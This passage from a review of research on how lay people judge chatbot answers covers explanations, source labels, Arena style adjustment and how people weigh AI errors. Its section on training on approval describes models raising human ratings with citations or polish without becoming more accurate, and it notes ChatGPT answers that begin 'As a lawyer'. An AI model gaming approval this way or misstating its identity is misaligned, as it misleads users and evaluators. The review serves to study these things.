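| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Justification rating when it was right | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Justification rating when it was wrong | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

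Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. They also roughly doubled the justification ratings, to nearly the same level for right answers (5.52) and wrong ones (5.51).

Sources were more useful. Without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. The justification ratings also differed by 0.55 points in the right direction. (People agreed more often with wrong bare answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study.)

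Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong and had provided links, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The participants who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may explain only part of the difference.

The links raised the justification rating even for wrong answers, from 2.81 to 3.90, so their presence alone probably made answers seem somewhat more credible. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate. Invented sources might have had the same effect without correcting anyone. In *Plausibility as Failure*, some raters gave high scores to answers with broken or irrelevant links.

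How often people check sources also depends on the setting. In a preliminary study, 16 people who used ChatGPT while thinking aloud opened sources at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. On the Brazil question, its answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or roughly half. Participants were less likely to agree with a wrong answer when the explanation contradicted it, but 69.7% still did, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

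This comparison is weaker than the others because the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study arose by chance. They appeared in explanations for three of the twelve questions, and those three may differ from the rest in other ways. A better test would take one wrong explanation and add or remove the contradictory figures. The six-week answer contradicts itself in a similar way.

### Reasons for either side

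A language model can usually produce reasons for any conclusion it is asked to defend. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) studied how such reasons affect judgements about everyday situations, which lay people can assess without special knowledge.

The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question they kept the correct answer and one wrong one, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write reasons for and against both. For "bedroom", the correct answer to the radio question, the reason in favour was that bedrooms are private, and the reason against was that people in many households share them.

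Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible answers were, from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). People rated each answer after reading the reasons for it, the reasons against it, or both. The researchers compared these ratings with those from an earlier study that used the same questions without any reasons.

| Reasons shown | Social: correct | Social: wrong | Difference | General: correct | General: wrong | Difference |
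|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Adding reasons against an answer lowered its rating whether it was correct or wrong, and the ratings of correct answers fell by more than a point. Adding reasons in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered those of correct ones. All three kinds of added text narrowed the difference in ratings between correct and wrong answers.

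Palta and colleagues suggest that the surprising drop occurs because people expect others not to argue for what is already obvious. When a reader sees an argument that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio, they may begin to wonder whether it is. The scale may have added to this effect. Its label for 3 was "plausible", so a reader could take an argument that an answer is plausible as a reason to give it a middling score.

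The comparison between answers with reasons and answers without them also involves two studies with different participants, who may have used the scale differently. The comparison between reasons for and reasons against doesn't have this problem. For correct answers to the social questions, ratings in those two conditions differed by 1.12 points.

Changing a rating after reading such reasons can be rational. Someone who hadn't thought of shared bedrooms, for example, has learned of a real exception. But GPT-4o's ability to supply a reason is almost no evidence for the answer, because it supplied one for every answer on request. To use the reasons well, a judge has to consider how often the exception applies. A tenant who asks a chatbot why the landlord must return the deposit should be similarly cautious about the reasons it gives.

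### Adjusting for style

Public comparisons of chatbots can't match their answers by hand, since visitors bring their own questions. Arena instead adjusts its rankings for style by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. With terms for length and headings, the model becomes

log-odds that A beats B = *θ*_A − *θ*_B + *γ* × (difference in length) + *δ* × (difference in number of headings).

The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses. A computer estimates *γ*, *δ* and the strengths *θ* together from the votes. The strengths then describe how often we would expect A to win if both answers had the same length and number of headings.

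Suppose A beats B in 62% of votes. The log-odds are ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of this in the model, the remaining 0.19 is less than half of A's original lead in log-odds and corresponds to a win rate of about 55%.

Whether it should disappear depends on why the longer answers won. Suppose A is longer because it asks where the tenant lives and explains that deadlines differ between states. Voters who prefer A for that reason are choosing better advice, but the model has no term for good advice, so its estimate of the length effect can include that advantage. If only 0.10 of the 0.30 came from length itself, the right adjustment would leave 0.39, or a win rate of about 60%. Adjusting for politeness in the Amsterdam experiments raised much the same problem.

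Votes alone aren't enough to determine how to divide the 0.30. A researcher could estimate the effect of length itself by padding some answers with sentences that add nothing and having people compare them with the originals. That estimate would still be an average, so if padding helps flawed answers more than sound ones, as polish did in the invented 2×2 example, a single *γ* will correct too much for some answers and too little for others.

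The adjustment also corrects only for features that have been measured, such as length and headings, which are easy to count. A chatbot can still gain votes through flattery or a confident tone. The unadjusted 62% is the better figure for predicting which chatbot people will choose, because the answers will still differ in length in ordinary use.

### Training on approval

Developers who train models on human ratings may pass these preferences on to the models. Kim and colleagues think this is probably why chatbots explain their answers without being asked. The preference for explanations is sensible, but training can make a feature a less reliable sign of quality. If raters reward citations, and adding a citation is easier than getting the law right, a model can raise its ratings by citing a statute in flawed answers too, which moves the ratio of 2 in the earlier example towards 1.

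Higher approval after training therefore may not mean that a model has become more accurate. Suppose judges approve 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones before training, and 80% and 60% afterwards. If half of its answers are correct both before and after training, overall approval rises from 55% to 70% although accuracy hasn't changed. The difference in approval between correct and wrong answers falls from 30 to 20 percentage points, so the judges have also become worse at telling them apart.

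To detect this, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training on approval, using questions with verified answers. Chen and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Palta and colleagues all used models that had already been trained. Their experiments show that text from such models can mislead people, but not how much of that effect comes from training on approval. Some of it may come from the human writing that the models first learned from, much of which is also fluent, detailed and confident.

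## How source labels and expectations change the rating

Judges may rate the same answer differently depending on its *source label*, which tells them who or what wrote it. Suppose one group reads the six-week answer about the deposit under the label "Written by a housing lawyer", and another reads it under "Written by an AI chatbot". If the first group rates it higher, the wording can't be the reason.

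With only two groups, a researcher can't tell whether the lawyer's label raised the rating or the chatbot's lowered it, so a third group has to read the answer without a label. As with polish, the researcher also needs to show the sound seven-week version under each label, to find out whether a label makes people worse at telling the sound answer from the flawed one or only makes them rate both higher.

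The comparison works only if people notice and understand the label. Someone who clicks past it is in effect in the group without a label, and enough such people would make a real effect look small. Researchers therefore include a *manipulation check*, a question about what the label was. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* acknowledges the problem of lacking such a check in one of its experiments. Participants said how they expected an AI avatar to act in a moral dilemma, but the researchers did not ask whether they had imagined a machine deciding for itself or a human operating the avatar, so their answers may partly reflect what they expect of humans.

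### Fallacies under a human label

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 American adults short comments on news articles and told them different things about who had written each one. One comment argued that people in Nepal should keep up their traditional fear of snakes because it had saved lives for so long. This is an appeal to tradition, one of eight fallacies in the study. The researchers chose fairly neutral topics, such as digital rights and the environment, because people are more lenient towards a fallacy when they already agree with its conclusion.

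Each of the 48 articles had one fallacious comment and one sound one. Each participant read one comment on each of 32 articles, and half of those comments were fallacious. The comments came from an existing collection and the two on each article weren't edited versions of a single text, so they may have differed in more than the fallacy. This doesn't affect the comparison between source labels, because the same comments appeared under every label.

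Each participant saw only one label, which applied to all 32 comments. Participants rated the logical accuracy of each comment from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"):

| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Sound–flawed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
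| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The label hardly affected the ratings of sound comments, but fallacious comments scored almost a point higher under the two labels that named a human as the main author than without a label. Sound comments outscored fallacious ones by 1.47 points without a label and by only 0.42 under the human label.

The AI label made little difference. Fallacious comments received an average rating of 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Participants seem to have excused fallacies by humans rather than penalised fallacies by AI.

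In written answers, participants described "human with AI assistance" as a person's own ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" as AI's ideas refined by a person. This may explain why the first label had a similar effect to the human label and the second had a similar effect to the AI label.

Nahar and colleagues suggest that people who saw the two human-led labels relied more on the label and thought less about the argument. Those participants did spend less time on the task, about 25 minutes compared with 28. But they may have spent less time because they saw nothing wrong with the comments and so had less to think about.

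Another possibility is that people read a comment more charitably when they think a human wrote it. A reader who imagines a villager with long experience of snakes may supply a good reason that the comment leaves out. To test this, researchers could hide each comment after it is rated and ask readers to name the weakest step in its reasoning. Charitable readers should be able to name the gap they filled in, while inattentive readers should not.

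Participants were about equally confident in their ratings of fallacious comments whatever the label. Average confidence was between 3.79 and 3.90 out of 5 in every group, including among those who rated the fallacies a point higher.

In the manipulation check at the end, 82.2% of participants identified their label correctly, but only 67.3% did so for "AI with human assistance", which some people confused with the reverse. Nahar and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 415 participants who had answered correctly and found nearly the same means. Reporting both analyses is sensible because excluding people who fail the check can itself bias the comparison. The exclusion removed about a third of the "AI with human assistance" group, and those who remained may have been more attentive than the members of other groups.

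People can also remember a label without believing it. Some participants who saw the human label suspected AI because the comments seemed so polished, while some who saw the AI label took typos as a sign of a human author. Humans had written all the comments with AI assistance, as the researchers explained afterwards.

The effect is large, but it comes from a single experiment. Participants knew the study was about errors in reasoning, and they probably saw more fallacies than people meet in ordinary reading. A comment on the news also differs from a chatbot's advice, because a tenant who asks a chatbot about a deposit knows that a machine will answer. For chatbots, the most relevant comparison is between the AI label and no label, and the study found little difference between them. A company might also say that a lawyer had checked its chatbot's answers. The closest label in the study, "AI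 with human assistance", had no detectable effect on the ratings either, though people may be more impressed by a lawyer's involvement than by unspecified human help.

### What people expect of a model

Chatbot users usually know they are using AI, but they may have very different ideas of how good it is. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether these expectations last once people start using a model. They assigned 162 American participants to one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and first showed them a web page that described a model's age and abilities.

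A third of participants read a description of the model they were about to use. Another third read about a better model, such as GPT-5 when they would be using GPT-3.5, and the rest read about a worse one. Everyone had to pass a three-question manipulation check before continuing.

Participants then worked with the model on three tasks. They tried to reproduce a picture with an image generator, wrote to an employer about a sales job, and invented funny phrases from sets of letters, such as "Prolific Users Get Tired" for PUGT.

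Before the tasks, participants rated the model's intelligence 5.46 out of 7 if the page had oversold it, 5.33 if the page was accurate, and 4.79 if the page had undersold it. Afterwards, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The description also affected how people worked, most clearly in the task with the letters. Participants with an oversold model sent more but shorter messages and mostly gave the model orders. Those with an undersold model wrote longer messages and developed ideas with it. The first group also submitted phrases closer to the model's wording, with a similarity of 0.32 compared with 0.17 for the second group, where 1 means identical.

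GPT-5 scored the finished work. Better models led to better work, with an estimated effect of 0.44 (p = 0.0006). A more flattering description had an estimated effect of 0.14 on the same scale, which was not significant (p = 0.276). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.39, so the true effect of the description could be zero or nearly as large as the estimated effect of the model. The result therefore doesn't establish Morabito and colleagues' conclusion that the description didn't affect quality.

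The researchers also examined why people changed their minds about a model. The quality of the finished work did not significantly predict the change on either of two questionnaires (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11). Whether the model had met participants' expectations predicted it much better (0.47 and 0.50), as did how much more capable they felt of doing the tasks with it (0.47 and 0.36). The paper concludes in its title that people rate the pitch and not the product.

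That conclusion goes too far, because the analysis examined changes in ratings, not final ratings. Someone who expects an excellent model, gets one and does excellent work has no reason to change their opinion. Their final rating may be high because the model performed well, yet this analysis would show no effect of performance. Also, asking people whether a model exceeded their expectations is close to asking whether their opinion of it has risen.

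The quality scores were also noisy, which makes any relationship harder to detect. GPT-5's scores correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. The study gives good evidence that a model's description affects its ratings, but much weaker evidence that its performance doesn't.

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards. It probably applies more to ratings that companies collect inside a named product than to Arena, where voters compare anonymous answers. But a model's reputation can still affect Arena votes if voters recognise its style.

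### Blind and labelled advice

A *blind* rating is one the judge gives without knowing the source. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) collected blind ratings from 286 American adults. Participants read ten pairs of short passages about why an action, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, is or isn't wrong. In each pair, a university student had written one passage and GPT-4 had written the other, but participants didn't know AI was involved.

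Participants preferred GPT-4's passages to the students' on almost every question, including which author seemed more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. The students were taking an introductory philosophy course and wrote only a few sentences each, although the researchers selected the best of their answers. GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'.

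Aharoni and colleagues then asked who had written the passages, offering several groups of students and "some other source" as options, so participants who already suspected a computer could say so unprompted. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and participants identified it more often than chance. Participants didn't rate the quality of the passages again after the reveal, so the study can't show how an AI label would have affected the ratings.

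Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, compared blind and labelled ratings. They took 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law and got an answer to each from ChatGPT-4o and from a British lawyer specialising in that field. In the first of three experiments, 100 people in the UK each read nine answers by ChatGPT and nine by lawyers. Half saw who had written each answer, and the others knew only that the answers came from both sources. Everyone rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

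| | ChatGPT | Lawyers | ChatGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 |
| Source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 |

ChatGPT clearly led when the source was hidden, but with labels its lead was small enough to be due to chance. The lawyers' mean rating was 0.56 points higher with labels than without, and ChatGPT's was 0.19 higher. As with the news comments, there was no sign that an AI label lowered ratings.

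The evidence that labels reduced ChatGPT's lead is weak, however. The p-value was 0.04, and the *Bayes factor* was 1.58, which means the data were only about one and a half times as likely if labels changed the lead as if they didn't. The evidence for the blind preference is stronger, because a second experiment with 78 new participants repeated only the blind condition and ChatGPT again scored higher (7.08 against 6.82).

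In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely it was that a lawyer or a language model had written each answer. Given one random answer of each kind, an average participant would rate the lawyer's answer as more likely to be a lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Participants in the blind conditions may therefore have had some idea of who wrote the answers.

Three of ChatGPT's answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the third experiment. In the first two, these phrases may also have misled readers by acting as false source labels.

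Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct. In one question, someone's father had received a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT used that title in its answer, while the lawyer presumed the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. Few lay readers could say which answer was safer to follow. The study therefore can't show whether ChatGPT's advice was generally worse, in which case people were wrong to prefer it when they didn't know the source, or better, in which case the labels may have hidden its advantage.

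GPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o are now old models, so these ratings are a poor guide to how people would compare current models with students or lawyers. The effect of the labels may also have changed as people have become more used to AI.

### Distrust and over-trust together

Some studies find that people distrust AI, and others find that they trust it too much. Both can be true, partly because the studies compare different things. Nahar and colleagues measured what people think of the source by changing the label on the same text. Aharoni and colleagues hid the source and compared different texts, which measures what people think of the writing. A person may prefer a chatbot's writing to a lawyer's and still trust lawyers more.

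In the first legal experiment, source labels offset most of the preference for ChatGPT's text. When participants didn't know the source, they rated ChatGPT's text 0.49 points higher than the lawyers'. Labels raised the lawyers' ratings by 0.56 points and ChatGPT's by 0.19, which reduced the lead to 0.12. A researcher who saw only the labelled ratings might have thought that people had no preference between the texts.

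"Distrust" and "over-trust" can also be measured against different standards. Suppose people follow a lawyer's advice 80% of the time and a chatbot's 70% of the time, while the lawyer is right in 95% of cases and the chatbot in 50%. People trust the chatbot less than they trust the lawyer, but they still follow it more often than its accuracy warrants. Showing over-trust requires knowing how often the advice is right, which the legal experiments didn't measure.

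The effect of a source label also depends on the task. Schneiders and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed numerical estimates and forecasts more closely when they believed an algorithm had made them. They also cite a study of medical advice in which people found AI's advice less reliable and less empathetic, even when a doctor had supervised it. People may reasonably expect a computer to be better at forecasting than at understanding a patient.

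Labels also differ in how precisely they identify the source. "AI" covers both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, which participants in Morabito and colleagues' study expected to differ in intelligence, and "human" could mean a stranger on a news website or a specialist in property law.

### When a label is good evidence

A judge who can't check a fact has good reason to consider who is stating it. Suppose lawyers give the correct deadline for returning a deposit in 95% of their answers and a chatbot does so in 80%. The odds that the deadline is correct are then 19 to 1 for a lawyer and 4 to 1 for the chatbot. The judge notices that the answer never asks where the tenant lives. If this omission is four times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones, whatever the source, the judge should divide both odds by four:

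19 / 4 = 4.75, or a probability of about 83%, and 4 / 4 = 1, or a probability of 50%.

The judge should therefore be more confident in the deadline under the lawyer's label, even though the text is identical.

A judge who compares 42 days with 45 can see that the six-week answer is wrong, whoever wrote it. A judge who is unsure of their own reasoning may still give the source some weight, since an apparent mistake in a lawyer's argument could be the judge's own misreading. But this hardly excuses the ratings of the news comments, because participants had to judge only the reasoning in front of them, and knowing that an author is human doesn't show that the author is trained in logic.

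A label can also be a good reason to act on advice without making the advice any sounder. Schneiders and colleagues point out that lawyers who advise badly risk losing their licence and being sued for negligence. A tenant may therefore sensibly feel safer acting on a lawyer's letter than on the same words from a chatbot.

The same applies to expectations of a model. The scores on the web page in Morabito and colleagues' study came mainly from a public leaderboard, which is reasonable evidence of ability when the page describes the right model. Participants had no way of knowing that it might describe a different one. Three short tasks add only a little evidence, so it can be rational for users to still give the description some weight afterwards. If the description still affected their ratings after months of use, that would be an error.

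A study of whether people notice flawed reasoning should therefore hide the source and ask afterwards whether judges guessed it. A study meant to predict whether tenants will act on a chatbot's advice should show the label they would see in practice. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rank the five kinds of label, 461 of the 505 put "no source disclosure" last, although the group without a label had shown the largest difference between sound and fallacious comments.

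## How people judge an AI system's mistakes

People also think less of a chatbot when they notice a mistake, and some mistakes lower their opinion more than others. Suppose that in the deposit case one chatbot gets the deadline wrong, while another gets it right but treats 42 days as longer than 45. A human adviser who had just moved from another state could make the first mistake, but hardly any adviser would make the second, so the tenant may think much worse of the second chatbot.

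Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI system's errors by what the same errors would mean if a human made them. They call this *human projection*. In one experiment, they measured how reasonable an error was by asking people what percentage of reasonable humans would misunderstand the question the same way. An error can be reasonable in this sense even when the answer is useless.

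### How much one error should matter

In humans, failing an easy question is a worse sign than failing a hard one. To put invented numbers on this, suppose a judge starts out 70% sure that whoever is answering is able, and then sees one wrong answer:

| Question failed | Chance of failing if able | Chance of failing if not able | Probability of being able after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
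| Hard for people | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Either, if human difficulty makes no difference | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The first result comes from Bayes' rule:

(0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.014 / 0.104 ≈ 0.13.

The first two rows describe human answerers. If a chatbot's failures are unrelated to what people find hard, the third row applies to every question. A judge who treats that chatbot like a person will lower their estimate to 0.13 after it fails an easy question, when the correct estimate is 0.54. Projection can also make people overestimate the chatbot. If it answered the hard question correctly, the judge would raise the estimate from 0.70 to 0.88, when the correct estimate is only 0.76.

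Projection can also be partial. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, the difficulty that people perceive for the AI is

*λ* × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − *λ*) × (difficulty for the AI),

where *λ* is 1 for someone who projects fully and 0 for someone who doesn't project at all.

### Predicting success in mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school tests. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. An August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones.

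Next, 222 participants predicted whether a randomly chosen person had solved particular problems, and 911 predicted whether ChatGPT had. For each extra percentage point of difficulty, participants lowered their estimated chance of success by about two-thirds of a point for a person and a third of a point for ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. Participants had to try each problem before predicting, which may have made them think more about its difficulty.

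The weaker slope for ChatGPT could mean that people project only partly, or that they think ChatGPT is better at mathematics than most people, since a more able answerer's accuracy falls less on hard problems. Among the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about humans, the slope for humans was 0.35, close to the slope of 0.32 for ChatGPT among other participants. This favours the second explanation.

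Participants next predicted ChatGPT's success on a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and predicted again. As the hypothesis implies, they lowered their estimates more when it had failed an easier problem. But the estimated slope implies that estimates fell only about 5 percentage points more after a typical easy failure than after a typical hard one. In the invented example, the corresponding gap in expected success on another hard question is 16 points. The problem's difficulty mattered more after successes, where the gap was about 13 points.

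Another experiment examined whether projection leads people to use AI for the wrong tasks. People solved 78% of the problems in an easy set and 23% in a hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. With ten problems of each kind, this should yield 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything. Participants made 60 practice decisions with feedback before choosing a policy.

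In one group, 59 participants saw an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its example answers. Another 58 saw a neutral "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best policy was found by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group. Because the groups were small, the true difference in how many people chose the AI for everything could be from about 4 to 35 percentage points.

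According to the model, someone who projects fully should never split the tasks, because they would expect an answerer who is better at one kind of task to be better at the other. But more than half of the Morgan group split them correctly. It seems that most people either projected only partly or learned from the feedback.

These figures come from a second round of the experiment. In the first round, with 309 people, the black box also reduced full adoption, but it didn't help people find the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so in the second round they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school". Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the first results.

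### Do newer models find the same things hard?

ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and its flat performance is a poor guide to how current models perform. In *The Shared Word* (2026), an evaluation on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. *BRIDGE* (2026) reports that task difficulty, estimated only from models' results, predicts how long people need to complete a task. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), which used sentences that readers easily misread, larger models matched the human ranking of difficulty more closely than smaller ones did.

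But models do not always struggle with the same tasks as people, and the exceptions are large. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch puzzles that all three human judgements had got wrong. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models solving word puzzles missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easy. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that mark short school answers, found that agreement between human markers did not reliably predict how well a model would do.

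So someone who expects a chatbot to struggle where people struggle will often be partly right. The third row of the invented example is an extreme case, and on many tasks a chatbot's results probably fall somewhere between that row and the human rows.

### Useless answers about parenting

The experiment that measured reasonableness directly used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to one in a stored collection and displays that question's answer, which a human has already checked. When it goes wrong, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks for the best brand of car seat, Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

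Dreyfuss and Raux labelled about 2,200 real conversations and found around 40 pairs in which two users asked the same thing in different words and Dewey misunderstood both. Parents rated how reasonable the misunderstandings were, and others rated how useful the answers were. The researchers kept five pairs in which both answers had the same low median usefulness rating but one misunderstanding was rated clearly more reasonable than the other.

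In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the more reasonable of each pair for 451 participants and the less reasonable for the other 454. After each answer, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated their trust in it. Both measures fell after the useless answers, but the fall was 80% larger for the estimates and 75% larger for trust when the errors were less reasonable.

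In *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings* (Raux, 2024), participants finally chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the more reasonable errors, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. Raux had preregistered the choice of link as a main outcome, so that result is fairly convincing. The result for later use is much less convincing because it rests on about 15 people in the first group and 6 in the second.

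It is less certain that the paired answers were equally useless. The registered plan was to collect about 20 usefulness ratings per answer, and a study with so few could easily miss a half-point difference on the five-point scale. However, the gap in link choices was still about 9 percentage points after adjusting for rated usefulness.

A bigger worry is that the two users in each pair worded their questions differently. Some misunderstandings may have seemed reasonable because the question was vague, and participants may have blamed the user instead of Dewey. A study with matched controls could avoid this by showing both errors in reply to the same question.

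### Errors on easy tasks

Experiments with other kinds of AI give mixed results. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a system that detects people near railway tracks. Missing somebody who was barely visible lowered the rating by about 30 points, and missing somebody easy to see lowered it by about 12 points more. These ratings may reflect blame as well as expectations about future mistakes, since a person can find a miss inexcusable without thinking it makes further misses more likely.

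In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used bids to measure how well people expected an AI tool to perform. They showed 577 American adults the tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

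Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The true gap is unlikely to be more than about 4 cents, which is below the 5 cents that Anthis and colleagues had set as the smallest gap that would matter.

One reason may be that the pattern was easy to learn, since the diagrams came in order of difficulty and participants saw a summary of the errors. Someone who realised that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. Participants' opinion of how useful AI is fell slightly more after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after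 five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. They may have relied more on their knowledge of people because they knew less about AI.

### From one question to another

A single mistake may change how well people expect an AI system to answer quite different questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate.

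For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how one was answered didn't change people's expectations about the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's expectations. Its predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect expectations about a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer probably would. Human projection implies this pattern, because nearly everyone can answer the easy question, so only a failure is informative.

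The same habit can make a better model more dangerous. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user of the first model would not try it on calculus, but a user who sees the second solve multivariable problems will trust it with single-variable ones and get wrong answers.

They also report that, of eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when users needed to be only 50% confident before relying on an answer, and worst when they needed to be 99% confident. The ranking at 99% means little, because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The scores also relied on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, and all the models are now old.

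### When an odd error is good evidence

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the parents drew the wrong conclusion, because Dewey is accurate overall despite its strange mistakes. But one accurate chatbot that makes odd errors can't show that odd errors are uninformative. How informative they are depends on how much more often weak systems make them than strong ones. There is some evidence that weak systems do make them more often. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), which used the ARC set of abstract visual puzzles, statistical classifiers could distinguish weaker models' errors from human errors more easily than they could distinguish stronger models' errors from human ones. A user who knows nothing else about a chatbot may therefore be right to take an odd error as a bad sign. Dreyfuss and Raux themselves decline to call projection a bias.

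The inference is weaker when strong systems make the same errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that almost every leading model of the time made mistakes on simple tasks, even with faulty questions removed. The inference also fails when the error comes from a part of the system that has little to do with the user's next question. Dewey has trouble matching questions, so a mismatched reply about baby food is almost no evidence of how good its advice is when the match is right.

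How much an error reveals about a chatbot also depends on how the user came across it. Suppose a good chatbot makes an absurd mistake once in 1,000 answers and a poor one makes it once in 20. A user who gets the mistake in a single answer has strong evidence that the chatbot is poor, because the poor one is 50 times as likely to make it. A widely shared screenshot of the mistake is almost no evidence, because either chatbot is almost certain to make it at least once in millions of answers.

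An odd error may also do less harm than a reasonable one. The tenant can notice that 42 is less than 45, but can't easily tell that the deadline isn't 30 days. If lay judges rate the first mistake more harshly, a developer who trains on their ratings could end up with a chatbot whose remaining mistakes are the hardest for people to catch.

None of these studies directly tested whether the reasonableness of a system's errors predicts how good the system is. Researchers could test this by collecting errors from many chatbots, having lay people rate each error as the parents did, and comparing the ratings with each chatbot's accuracy on new questions. If the number of errors predicts accuracy just as well without the ratings, people should count a chatbot's mistakes and pay less attention to how strange they look.

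## How well lay ratings track expert judgement

In an invented example, a housing lawyer checks 200 chatbot answers about deposits and finds 100 sound and 100 flawed. Lay judges who haven't seen the lawyer's verdicts call 80 of the sound answers and 50 of the flawed ones reasonable. The developer then gives every answer a warmer opening and a tidier layout, and new judges approve 90 of the sound answers and 67 of the flawed ones. The gap in approval has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 23. The polish may only have made judges more lenient, even though the smaller gap makes them seem worse at telling sound answers from flawed ones.

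### Discrimination and leniency

*Signal detection theory*, which comes from the study of perception, separates the two. It treats a yes-or-no verdict as a scale with a single threshold, and judges say "reasonable" when their impression of an answer is above it. Sound answers make a better impression on average, but the impressions of sound and flawed answers overlap.

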